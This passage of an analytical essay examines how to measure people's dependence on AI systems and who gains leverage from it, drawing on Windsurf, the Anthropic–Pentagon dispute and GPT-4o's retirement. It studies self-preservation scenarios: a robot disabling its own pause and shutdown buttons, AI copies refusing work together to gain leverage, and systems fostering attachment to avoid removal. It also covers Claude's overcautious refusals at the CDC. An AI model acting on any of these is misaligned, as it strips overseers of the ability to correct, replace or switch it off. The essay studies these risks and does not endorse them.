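A small example shows when the objection holds. Suppose an AI's service is worth 10 to a user and a rival's is worth 8. The AI may withhold its service or demand money, personal data or tedious extra work in return. These demands can reduce the user's benefit by any whole number from 0 to 10. The user accepts if they would be at least as well off as with the rival.

While the rival is in business, the user accepts a demand of 0, 1 or 2. A higher demand, or withholding the service, sends them to the rival. The AI can therefore bring about 4 outcomes, which is 2 bits of empowerment. If the rival closes, the user accepts every demand from 0 to 10, and the AI can also leave them with no service. That makes 12 outcomes, or about 3.6 bits.

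The user's dependence has risen from 2 to 10, and empowerment has risen with it, even though the AI has learned nothing new. The objection is therefore wrong about the formula itself.

But suppose an analyst built the model of the environment while the rival was still open, and described the user as someone who accepts costs up to 2 and refuses the rest. After the rival closes, this model still gives 4 outcomes and 2 bits. POWER behaves in the same way:

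| Measure | Rival open | Rival closed | Rival closed, user's behavior fixed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 3.6 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, random rewards | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| POWER, only goal is a high cost | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The POWER figures assume that the AI chooses an outcome once and stays with it. In the last row, the reward is the cost divided by 10.

Measures that count an AI's options miss dependence when the environment model leaves out how people respond to their alternatives. This mistake is easy to make because the simplest way to model users is to assume they will repeat what they did last month, when they still had alternatives.

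The AI may also have a mistaken model of its environment. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true workings of the environment, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An AI that hasn't noticed the rival's closure has an objective empowerment of 3.6 bits and a subjective empowerment of 2. Someone assessing risk should consider both, since the gap disappears as soon as the AI tries asking for more. Turner and colleagues made a similar adjustment to POWER by allowing for agents that don't know the best course of action. For example, a lottery player could win by choosing the right numbers, but it would be odd to say that a player who doesn't know those numbers has the power to win.

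### Why a high score may mean little

Even with an accurate model, an analyst can't infer dependence from the score. Suppose the rival is still open, and the AI can also set a status light to one of three colors whatever the user does. It can now bring about 4 × 3 = 12 outcomes and has 3.6 bits of empowerment, the same as an AI with no rival and no light. Letting the AI demand half-units as well would also raise the counts, to 6 outcomes with the rival and 22 without, but wouldn't change anyone's dependence.

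Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved a general version of this point for human users in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They showed that an interface can give a person unlimited empowerment over things that don't matter to any goal the person might have.

POWER can avoid the problem if the analyst chooses suitable goals. In the table, closing the rival raises POWER by only 0.12 when every outcome has a random reward, but multiplies it by five when the only goal is a high cost. In that case, POWER equals the user's dependence divided by 10. But to choose suitable goals, the analyst must already have found out most of what users need.

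Under the simplest definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent has at least as much power as before if it can still bring about everything it could before, including every gamble. This definition requires no counting or weighting, but it can't rank the two situations in the example. The AI without a rival can charge more, but it can no longer send the user to the rival, so neither set of outcomes contains the other.

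### When the AI does nothing

Now suppose the AI never demands anything but sometimes causes harm, perhaps through errors or by leaking private information. While the rival is open, users would switch the AI off for any harm above 2, because they could get 8 elsewhere. After the rival closes, they would tolerate harm up to 10. The AI can then cause more harm before users switch it off, although it did nothing to bring this about and may not know it.

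Empowerment can register this change because it concerns what the agent could do. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that the action probabilities that produce the maximum are not the ones the agent actually follows. In exchange-network terms, empowerment is closer to structural power than to power use.

Many applied studies instead use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures how much information the agent's actions carry under its actual behavior. An AI that always demands a cost of 0 has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, with or without a rival. Effective empowerment is therefore a poor warning sign for an AI that has a strong position but hasn't yet used it.

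Monitoring for power-seeking would not help either. Turner and colleagues define one action as more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more POWER. Here the increase comes from the rival's closure, whichever action the AI chooses, so an AI could pass every test for power-seeking while its users became less willing to switch it off.

The amount of harm people tolerate is a useful sign of dependence. It is close to Emerson's definition of power as the resistance one party could overcome in another, and researchers can look for it without access to the AI's internals. They could compare how many users leave after failures of different sizes, or ask users what would make them leave.

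However, the sign can mislead in both directions. A user who has never heard of the rival may tolerate harm up to 10, although leaving would make them only 2 worse off. Others may not notice the harm. An angry user may switch the AI off even if that leaves them worse off, much as people in bargaining experiments refuse deals they find unfair. The most harm users would tolerate also doesn't predict how much they will face. In a balanced outcome, for instance, the harm in the service example would be 1 with the rival and 5 without it.

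### How far ahead to look

Dependence often takes time to develop, so a measure's result can depend on its time horizon. Suppose the AI could drive the rival out of business by charging nothing for three periods, and could then charge 10 in every later period. If its only goal is high charges, this plan is worth 10 × γ³ per period, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.5 that is 1.25, less than the 2 it can already charge. At γ = 0.9 it is 7.29. The analyst's choice of γ therefore determines whether the AI appears able to gain a great deal or not much.

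Empowerment has the same difficulty. Suppose the AI observes only what happens to the user in the last period. Over one period, its empowerment is 2 bits. Over four periods, the AI can first remove the rival and then either charge any price up to 10 or leave the user with nothing. It can also keep the rival in business and send the user to it. These choices give 13 possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits.

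Turner and colleagues criticized empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their small environments, the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER avoids this by counting all future steps, but it still requires choosing the discount rate γ.

| Measure | What it records | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The results an agent could bring about and tell apart | A fixed number of steps |
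| Effective empowerment | How much the agent's usual actions change what follows | A fixed number of steps |
| POWER | How well the agent could do, averaged over possible goals | The whole future, with less weight on later steps |
| Tolerated harm | What people would put up with before leaving | The moment at which they decide |

### In defense of counting options

Option-based measures also cover kinds of power that have little to do with need. A robot that can lock everyone inside a building has power over them even if they would prefer to have nothing to do with it. Emerson's equations cover this case only indirectly, as they do blackmail, whereas an option-based measure counts locking the doors as one of the robot's options.

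These measures also account for other agents when the model includes them. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* computed empowerment in settings with several agents and found that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers an agent's empowerment. An agent that maximized its empowerment therefore avoided collisions with others without being told to.

This defense, however, requires the analyst to supply a model of how people would act in situations they haven't yet faced, such as the loss of every rival. Building this model is the hard part of measuring dependence, and the formulas for empowerment and POWER don't make it easier. Turner and colleagues wrote that they don't yet formally understand when, or why, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

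### POWER with several players

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), which Turner supervised, extended POWER to situations with several decision-makers. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get with everyone else's strategy fixed, averaged over its possible goals. In the service example, if the AI's only goal is a high cost, its POWER is 2 when the user's strategy is to accept costs up to 2, and 10 when the user's strategy is to accept any cost.

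This includes the user's response in the definition, but as one reader objected in the comments, somebody still has to find out what that response is. Stavrianos paid particular attention to Nash equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Requiring a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle the matter here. Suppose the rival has closed, the AI demands 2, and the user's strategy is to refuse anything higher. The AI can't gain by asking for more, and the user already accepts the only demand the AI makes, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the AI's POWER in it is still 2.

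The missing condition is that the user must also respond sensibly to demands the AI doesn't make. A user with no alternative who faced a demand for 7 would do better to accept it. A user who could make a binding promise to refuse would hold the AI to 2 even with no alternative, which is roughly what a union does with a strike vote. Turner said in a comment on the post that such commitments were outside the post's scope.

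Stavrianos also proved that in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the others' loss, the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only in a Nash equilibrium. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win because each could exploit the other's mistakes. Those opportunities disappear as the players improve.

The service example isn't constant-sum. The AI and the user have 10 to divide if they make a deal, but without one the user gets 8 from the rival, or nothing if the rival has closed. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes that POWER becomes scarcer in general as players' goals conflict more. The theorem doesn't prove that an AI company's gain in power is always its customers' loss.

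### Measuring people's power instead

Another approach is to measure the power that people have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should aim to increase it, using this measure for each person:

W = log₂ of the sum of V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. The exponent can be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham used 2 in their experiment. A person who can reliably reach any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Unlike empowerment, W can fall when people face more options than they can handle, because they make more mistakes.

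The measure can hide dependence, since V(g) includes the AI's help. Suppose a person can reach any of four goals with certainty when the AI helps, and with a probability of 0.5 when it doesn't. Their score is 2 bits with the AI and 0 without it. If their skills fade until their probability of reaching each goal alone is 0.25, their score without the AI falls to −2 bits. The score with the AI, which the AI is trying to raise, is still 2 bits, even though the person would now lose 4 bits without the AI instead of 2.

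Heitzig and Potham recognized this problem. They suggested making the system assume a small risk that it will start to act at random, or even against people's power. In a simplified version, the AI's objective is −1 ÷ 2ᵂ and the risk is only that it stops helping. With a 1% chance of stopping, the objective averages −0.2575 if the person keeps their skills and −0.2875 if they lose them, so the AI has a reason to help people stay capable. But the strength of that reason depends on somebody's guess about how often the system will fail. If the AI assumes a chance of only 0.01%, the difference shrinks from 0.03 to 0.0003, and almost any small convenience would outweigh it.

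Dependence can give such a system a reason to prevent people from stopping it. Heitzig and Potham analyzed a robot that could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In one calculation, a person could effectively reach 100 goals with the robot's help and had a 1% chance of pressing each available button at each step. In most cases, the robot would leave only the pause button working. It would disable both buttons only if the person could reach no more than about one goal alone, so people who depended on the robot for nearly everything would be unable to turn it off.

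In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops a similar approach, the robot doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, partly because the measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise don't claim that any of the three measures they compared would be a safe objective alone. In their simulations, the three measures (empowerment, one much like W, and a third) agreed on the best state only about half the time.

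They also derived a way to monitor how much power users keep, using records of their interactions with a deployed system. This could reveal that a system had stopped serving people's goals, but it would be less informative about dependence, because the records come from people who still have the system.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A measure that covers only the user can miss losses to other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5-by-5 grid. Each layout contained a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes into or out of the way. The researchers trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment under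 these assistants and under one that acted at random.

The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trying to achieve. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, those that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, and those that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference.

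In a preliminary test, they trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. It is not obvious how much weight each person should get, and an assistant in a real office would have to know what every bystander can do.

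These results show that other people's power belongs in the calculation, but they don't measure dependence. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learned to leave the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Without any assistant, the bystander would have stayed trapped anyway. Emerson would say that the bystander depended on the assistant, because only the assistant could move the box. The simulated people also followed fixed rules, so they could not change their behavior after repeated obstruction.

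### What people would lose

The most direct measure of dependence is what people would lose if the agent withdrew. This withdrawal loss is the value of what they have with the agent minus the value of the best they could get without it. In the service example, the loss is 10 − 8 = 2 while the rival is open and 10 after it closes. Status lights and finer prices don't change it. Lazar's advice on comparing cases of power suggests reporting the size of each person's loss, how much of their life it affects, and how many people would face it at once.

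In *The Benefits of Power Regularization*, Li and Dennis (2023) trained teams of cooperating agents to limit how much power any one of them had, either by exposing them to adversarial behavior during training or by adding a penalty for power. The teams avoided catastrophes when a member departed from its expected behavior, which is a more demanding test than withdrawal because a misbehaving agent can do more damage than an absent one. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) defines potential power for each pair of players in a game, so one player can have power over another who has none in return. But a relational measure like this also depends on what the analyst puts into the model. In the paper's version of a game between peasants and a landowner, the landowner has no power over the peasants because the model gives the landowner no actions to take.

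Withdrawal loss has its own difficulties because it depends on how long the agent is gone and whether people had warning. A user who loses 10 on the first day might find a replacement worth 6 within a month, and would then be losing 4. The loss also depends on whether one user loses the service or everyone does, since a backup may not be able to serve them all.

A large loss doesn't always mean that somebody has power, either. People would be badly off without a free mathematical formula, but nobody can take it away from them. A user with their own copy of an open-weight model is in a similar position. Withdrawal loss also fails as a measure of power in cases of coercion, since it is negative for a blackmail victim, who would be better off without the blackmailer. It fails in the same way for the robot that can lock the doors, a case that an option-based measure handles better.

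Training an AI to reduce withdrawal loss would create another problem, because the AI could make its own service worse instead of teaching users to manage without help or making it easy to move to a rival. If the service were worth 8 instead of 10, users would lose nothing by switching to the rival, but they would be worse off than before. A developer would therefore also have to reward usefulness, and decide how much of it to give up for a given reduction in dependence.

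## When people depend on an AI system, who gains the power?

When people depend on an AI system, leverage goes to whoever can withhold the service, wants something in return, and would be believed if they threatened to withhold it. Knowing how much people would lose without the system doesn't identify who holds this leverage. Today the holder is usually the company that develops the system, the government with authority over that company, or the organization that uses the system to serve others. An AI system could also hold it, but only under conditions that are hard to meet.

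### Withholding, wanting and being believed

The first two conditions follow from Emerson's definition of power, and the third from game theory, since a threat that nobody believes has little effect. Someone who wants nothing can still do harm by withholding a service, but gets no concessions.

Whether people believe a threat depends largely on how much the one making it would lose by carrying it out. Suppose a hospital would lose $5 million a year without its AI system, and the developer earns $400,000 a year in profit from the hospital. The developer threatens to leave unless the hospital pays $1 million more. If the developer has spare computing capacity, leaving would cost it $400,000 a year, so the hospital may doubt the threat and refuse to pay. If other customers are waiting to pay the same price for the capacity the hospital uses, leaving would cost the developer nothing. The hospital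 is equally dependent in both cases, but it has more reason to believe the threat in the second.

| Possible holder | Can it withhold the service? | What might it want? | Why would people believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if it hosts the model | Money, data, limits on use | It has other customers, or has cut someone off before |
| State | Yes, by giving the developer an order | Policy concessions, control over use | It can punish a developer that disobeys |
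| Deploying organization | Yes, from its own clients or staff | Fees, data, compliance | It already decides who gets access |
| AI system | Only if people can't override or replace it | Nothing, unless it has lasting goals | It would have to keep refusing under pressure |

The US government showed that it could withhold AI models in June 2026, when its order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

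The power of the organization that deploys an AI system is easy to overlook because the organization is itself a customer. Lazar points out that when public bodies use AI to help allocate housing, health care or visas, the decision-maker exercises power over the applicants. An applicant for public housing depends on the housing office, which could reject the application even without the software. The office may in turn depend on the developer, and the developer on the state.

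### How Windsurf lost its supply of Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all its direct supply of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models to Windsurf, a company whose software helps programmers write code. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and was willing to pay, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition, another software company, bought the company. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also mentioned limited computing capacity. With a shortage, Anthropic would have lost less by cutting Windsurf off, as in the hospital example.

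Windsurf depended on Anthropic, but it had alternatives. It got some capacity from other companies that host Claude, cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. As a deploying organization, it could also pass the shortage on to the users who brought it the least money, and it removed direct access to the Claude 3 models for people on its free plan.

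Anthropic could withhold its models, but there is no sign that it asked Windsurf for anything in return, so this was a refusal to deal rather than a hard bargain. Anthropic also sold Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf's product. A supplier that competes with its customers may gain more from a customer's trouble than from its payments, and then the customer can't solve the problem by offering a higher price. The cutoff probably made any later threat from Anthropic more believable, because other companies that build on Claude had seen what could happen to them.

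OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. This fits Kaplan's main explanation, although Anthropic was also working to expand its capacity.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of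 government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the two limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. But a buyer that badly needs a product has good reason to fear its supplier. Emerson's theory suggests that such a buyer will look for alternatives and want to keep the supply going until it finds them.

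The Pentagon did both. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that time. Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". The National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports that the court cited.

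The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was real but temporary, and replacing the model took about seven months. The Pentagon had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way in September. Claude was part of many systems, including the Maven data platform run by Palantir, and the Pentagon stopped using it only around the start of October, as *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported, citing the BBC. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

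Anthropic gained little leverage from those months because it had promised not to cut off the military and so couldn't credibly threaten to. In March, Amodei offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to supply the models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required. He said the aim was to avoid depriving the military of important tools during major combat operations. A cutoff would also have exposed the company to the penalties Trump had threatened.

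Anthropic depended on the Pentagon too. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Hegseth's order to contractors put far more at risk. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The company feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. The government had combined many threats into one, as the hegemon does in Clayton and colleagues' model.

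Anthropic still refused. The Pentagon therefore had considerable power over Anthropic, but not enough to overcome its resistance to these two uses.

The law also gave the company some protection that its bargaining position did not. In August, the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But in September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

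The two courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could withhold. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already deployed. Anthropic also couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and could enforce its limits only through the contract. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing some national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer that can't shut down a deployed model could still, in principle, build refusals into the next version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

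### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner complained loudly, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

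People who were attached to GPT-4o depended on OpenAI, because no other company could offer the same model. OpenAI could make them pay for it by bringing it back only for subscribers. But subscribers could stop paying, and their complaints worked a little like a coalition, because the company risked losing many of them at once. By February, far fewer people were using the model, so OpenAI had less to lose by retiring it.

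GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months without having to resist its removal. Users' dependence made it harder to switch off, as it did with the AI service whose rival closed.

That doesn't mean GPT-4o held power over OpenAI. An old theater has no power over the town council, even if its neighbors' campaign saves it from demolition. The case would be different if a system deliberately encouraged attachment to stay in use. This would be hard to detect, because training a model to please users could produce the same attachment even if the model had no such aim.

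### Could an AI system hold the power itself?

AI systems can already withhold a service in a small way by refusing requests. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals interrupted the agency's work, but Claude demanded nothing in return for ending them, and people could overrule it.

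Being unpredictable doesn't give an AI system leverage either. At a hearing in the Pentagon case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later warned in its opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Such shutdowns would be dangerous, but a system that may stop at any moment for no clear reason can't offer to keep working in return for a concession.

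An AI system would have leverage only if three things were true. Its operators would have to be unable to override, retrain or replace it before the interruption became too damaging. The system would need a goal that lasted beyond a single task and that people could help it achieve. And people would have to believe that it would keep refusing until they gave in.

The first of these is harder to meet than it looks, because companies usually run many copies of a model. If only one copy refuses to work, the company can use another, so the copies are as easy to replace as A and C in the three-line. They would have leverage only if they all refused together, like workers on strike. Human strikes often fail because some workers go back early. Copies of one model might hold out more easily, because they tend to respond to the same situation in similar ways. Even then, the company could switch to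 a different model, unless switching took too long.

Some scholars require less for a party to hold power. Lazar thinks one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could act differently, and isn't under someone else's effective control. Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. But if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, Lazar says they hold the power and the system is only a tool.

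Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They point to systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. They argue that a system counts as an actor because of its position and its effects, as a state or a company does. They don't claim that these systems are conscious or are persons.

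These accounts include a kind of influence that the withholding test leaves out, since a chatbot can change what people believe without withholding anything. But the loan example is weak evidence that software holds power. A rejected applicant depends on the bank, which can change the rules or buy different software. The bank can fully control the system even if no employee looks at individual applications. Saying that the software holds the power could also help the bank avoid responsibility.

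Lazar's condition about effective control deals with this problem better, although it can be hard to tell who has control. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic trained the model, the military decided how to use it, and neither could predict every answer. But the military was able to replace the model and did so.

### When institutions stop needing people

People can also lose power because others no longer depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they need human work. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts and offices. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will have less reason to serve people. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues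 think the loss of human influence could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

In Emerson's terms, citizens' power over the state equals the state's dependence on its citizens. Suppose the state's dependence on its citizens is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their dependence on the state is 6. The citizens have a power advantage of 2. AI then gives the state another source of labor and revenue, and the state's dependence falls to 3. If people who have lost their jobs now live on state payments, their dependence may rise to 9. The state would then have a power advantage of 6, even though the citizens have kept all their rights.

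A state can already replace almost any one worker, so citizens' power comes from being able to withhold work, taxes or obedience together, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A coalition helps only if the other side can't manage without it. AI could take that power away by replacing everyone in the coalition.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a large oil income and remains a strong democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, so established institutions may survive when a state becomes less dependent on its citizens in one way. However, Norway still needs its people's work, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

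One objection is that politicians in a democracy need votes, which AI can't supply. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws. A state that needed its citizens less would also lose less by reducing their rights. The reply seems strongest when a government ignores an election result. Somebody then has to refuse its orders, and an automated police force might obey them unless its developers had built in the kind of refusal that the Pentagon feared.

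Another objection is that the law protects people even if the state doesn't need them. Retired people, for instance, keep their rights and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people currently write, interpret and enforce the law, and that AI may take over much of this work. Retired people still vote and have relatives who work, so their treatment is a poor guide to how a state would treat a whole population it didn't need.

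Citizens might instead own shares in the companies that profit from AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay wealthy this way while losing influence over the economy. Owning shares would still protect people better than state payments, because shareholders can vote or sell their shares, while people who live on payments have little to withhold. But it would protect only people who own enough shares, and they would depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

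Competition gives companies a reason to please their customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. But most people can spend mainly because they work. Each company may save money by replacing its own workers, even if all companies would be better off with customers who have jobs. Competition among states has a similar problem, because people can threaten to move abroad only if another country wants them.

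How far automation goes also matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will progress without interruption. If progress stopped early, some people could gain power. Suppose a government needs ten kinds of work and AI can do nine of them. The people who do the tenth could bring everything to a halt, like the owner of the last plot of land a developer needs. They would gain much more than other citizens. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages likewise rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

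Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems as well as to a small group of people, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. By the withholding test, officials and company owners would gain power first, since they would decide who receives what the systems produce. AI systems would gain leverage over those people only if the systems had become irreplaceable and were pursuing something those people could provide. Ordinary citizens would have lost their leverage in either case.
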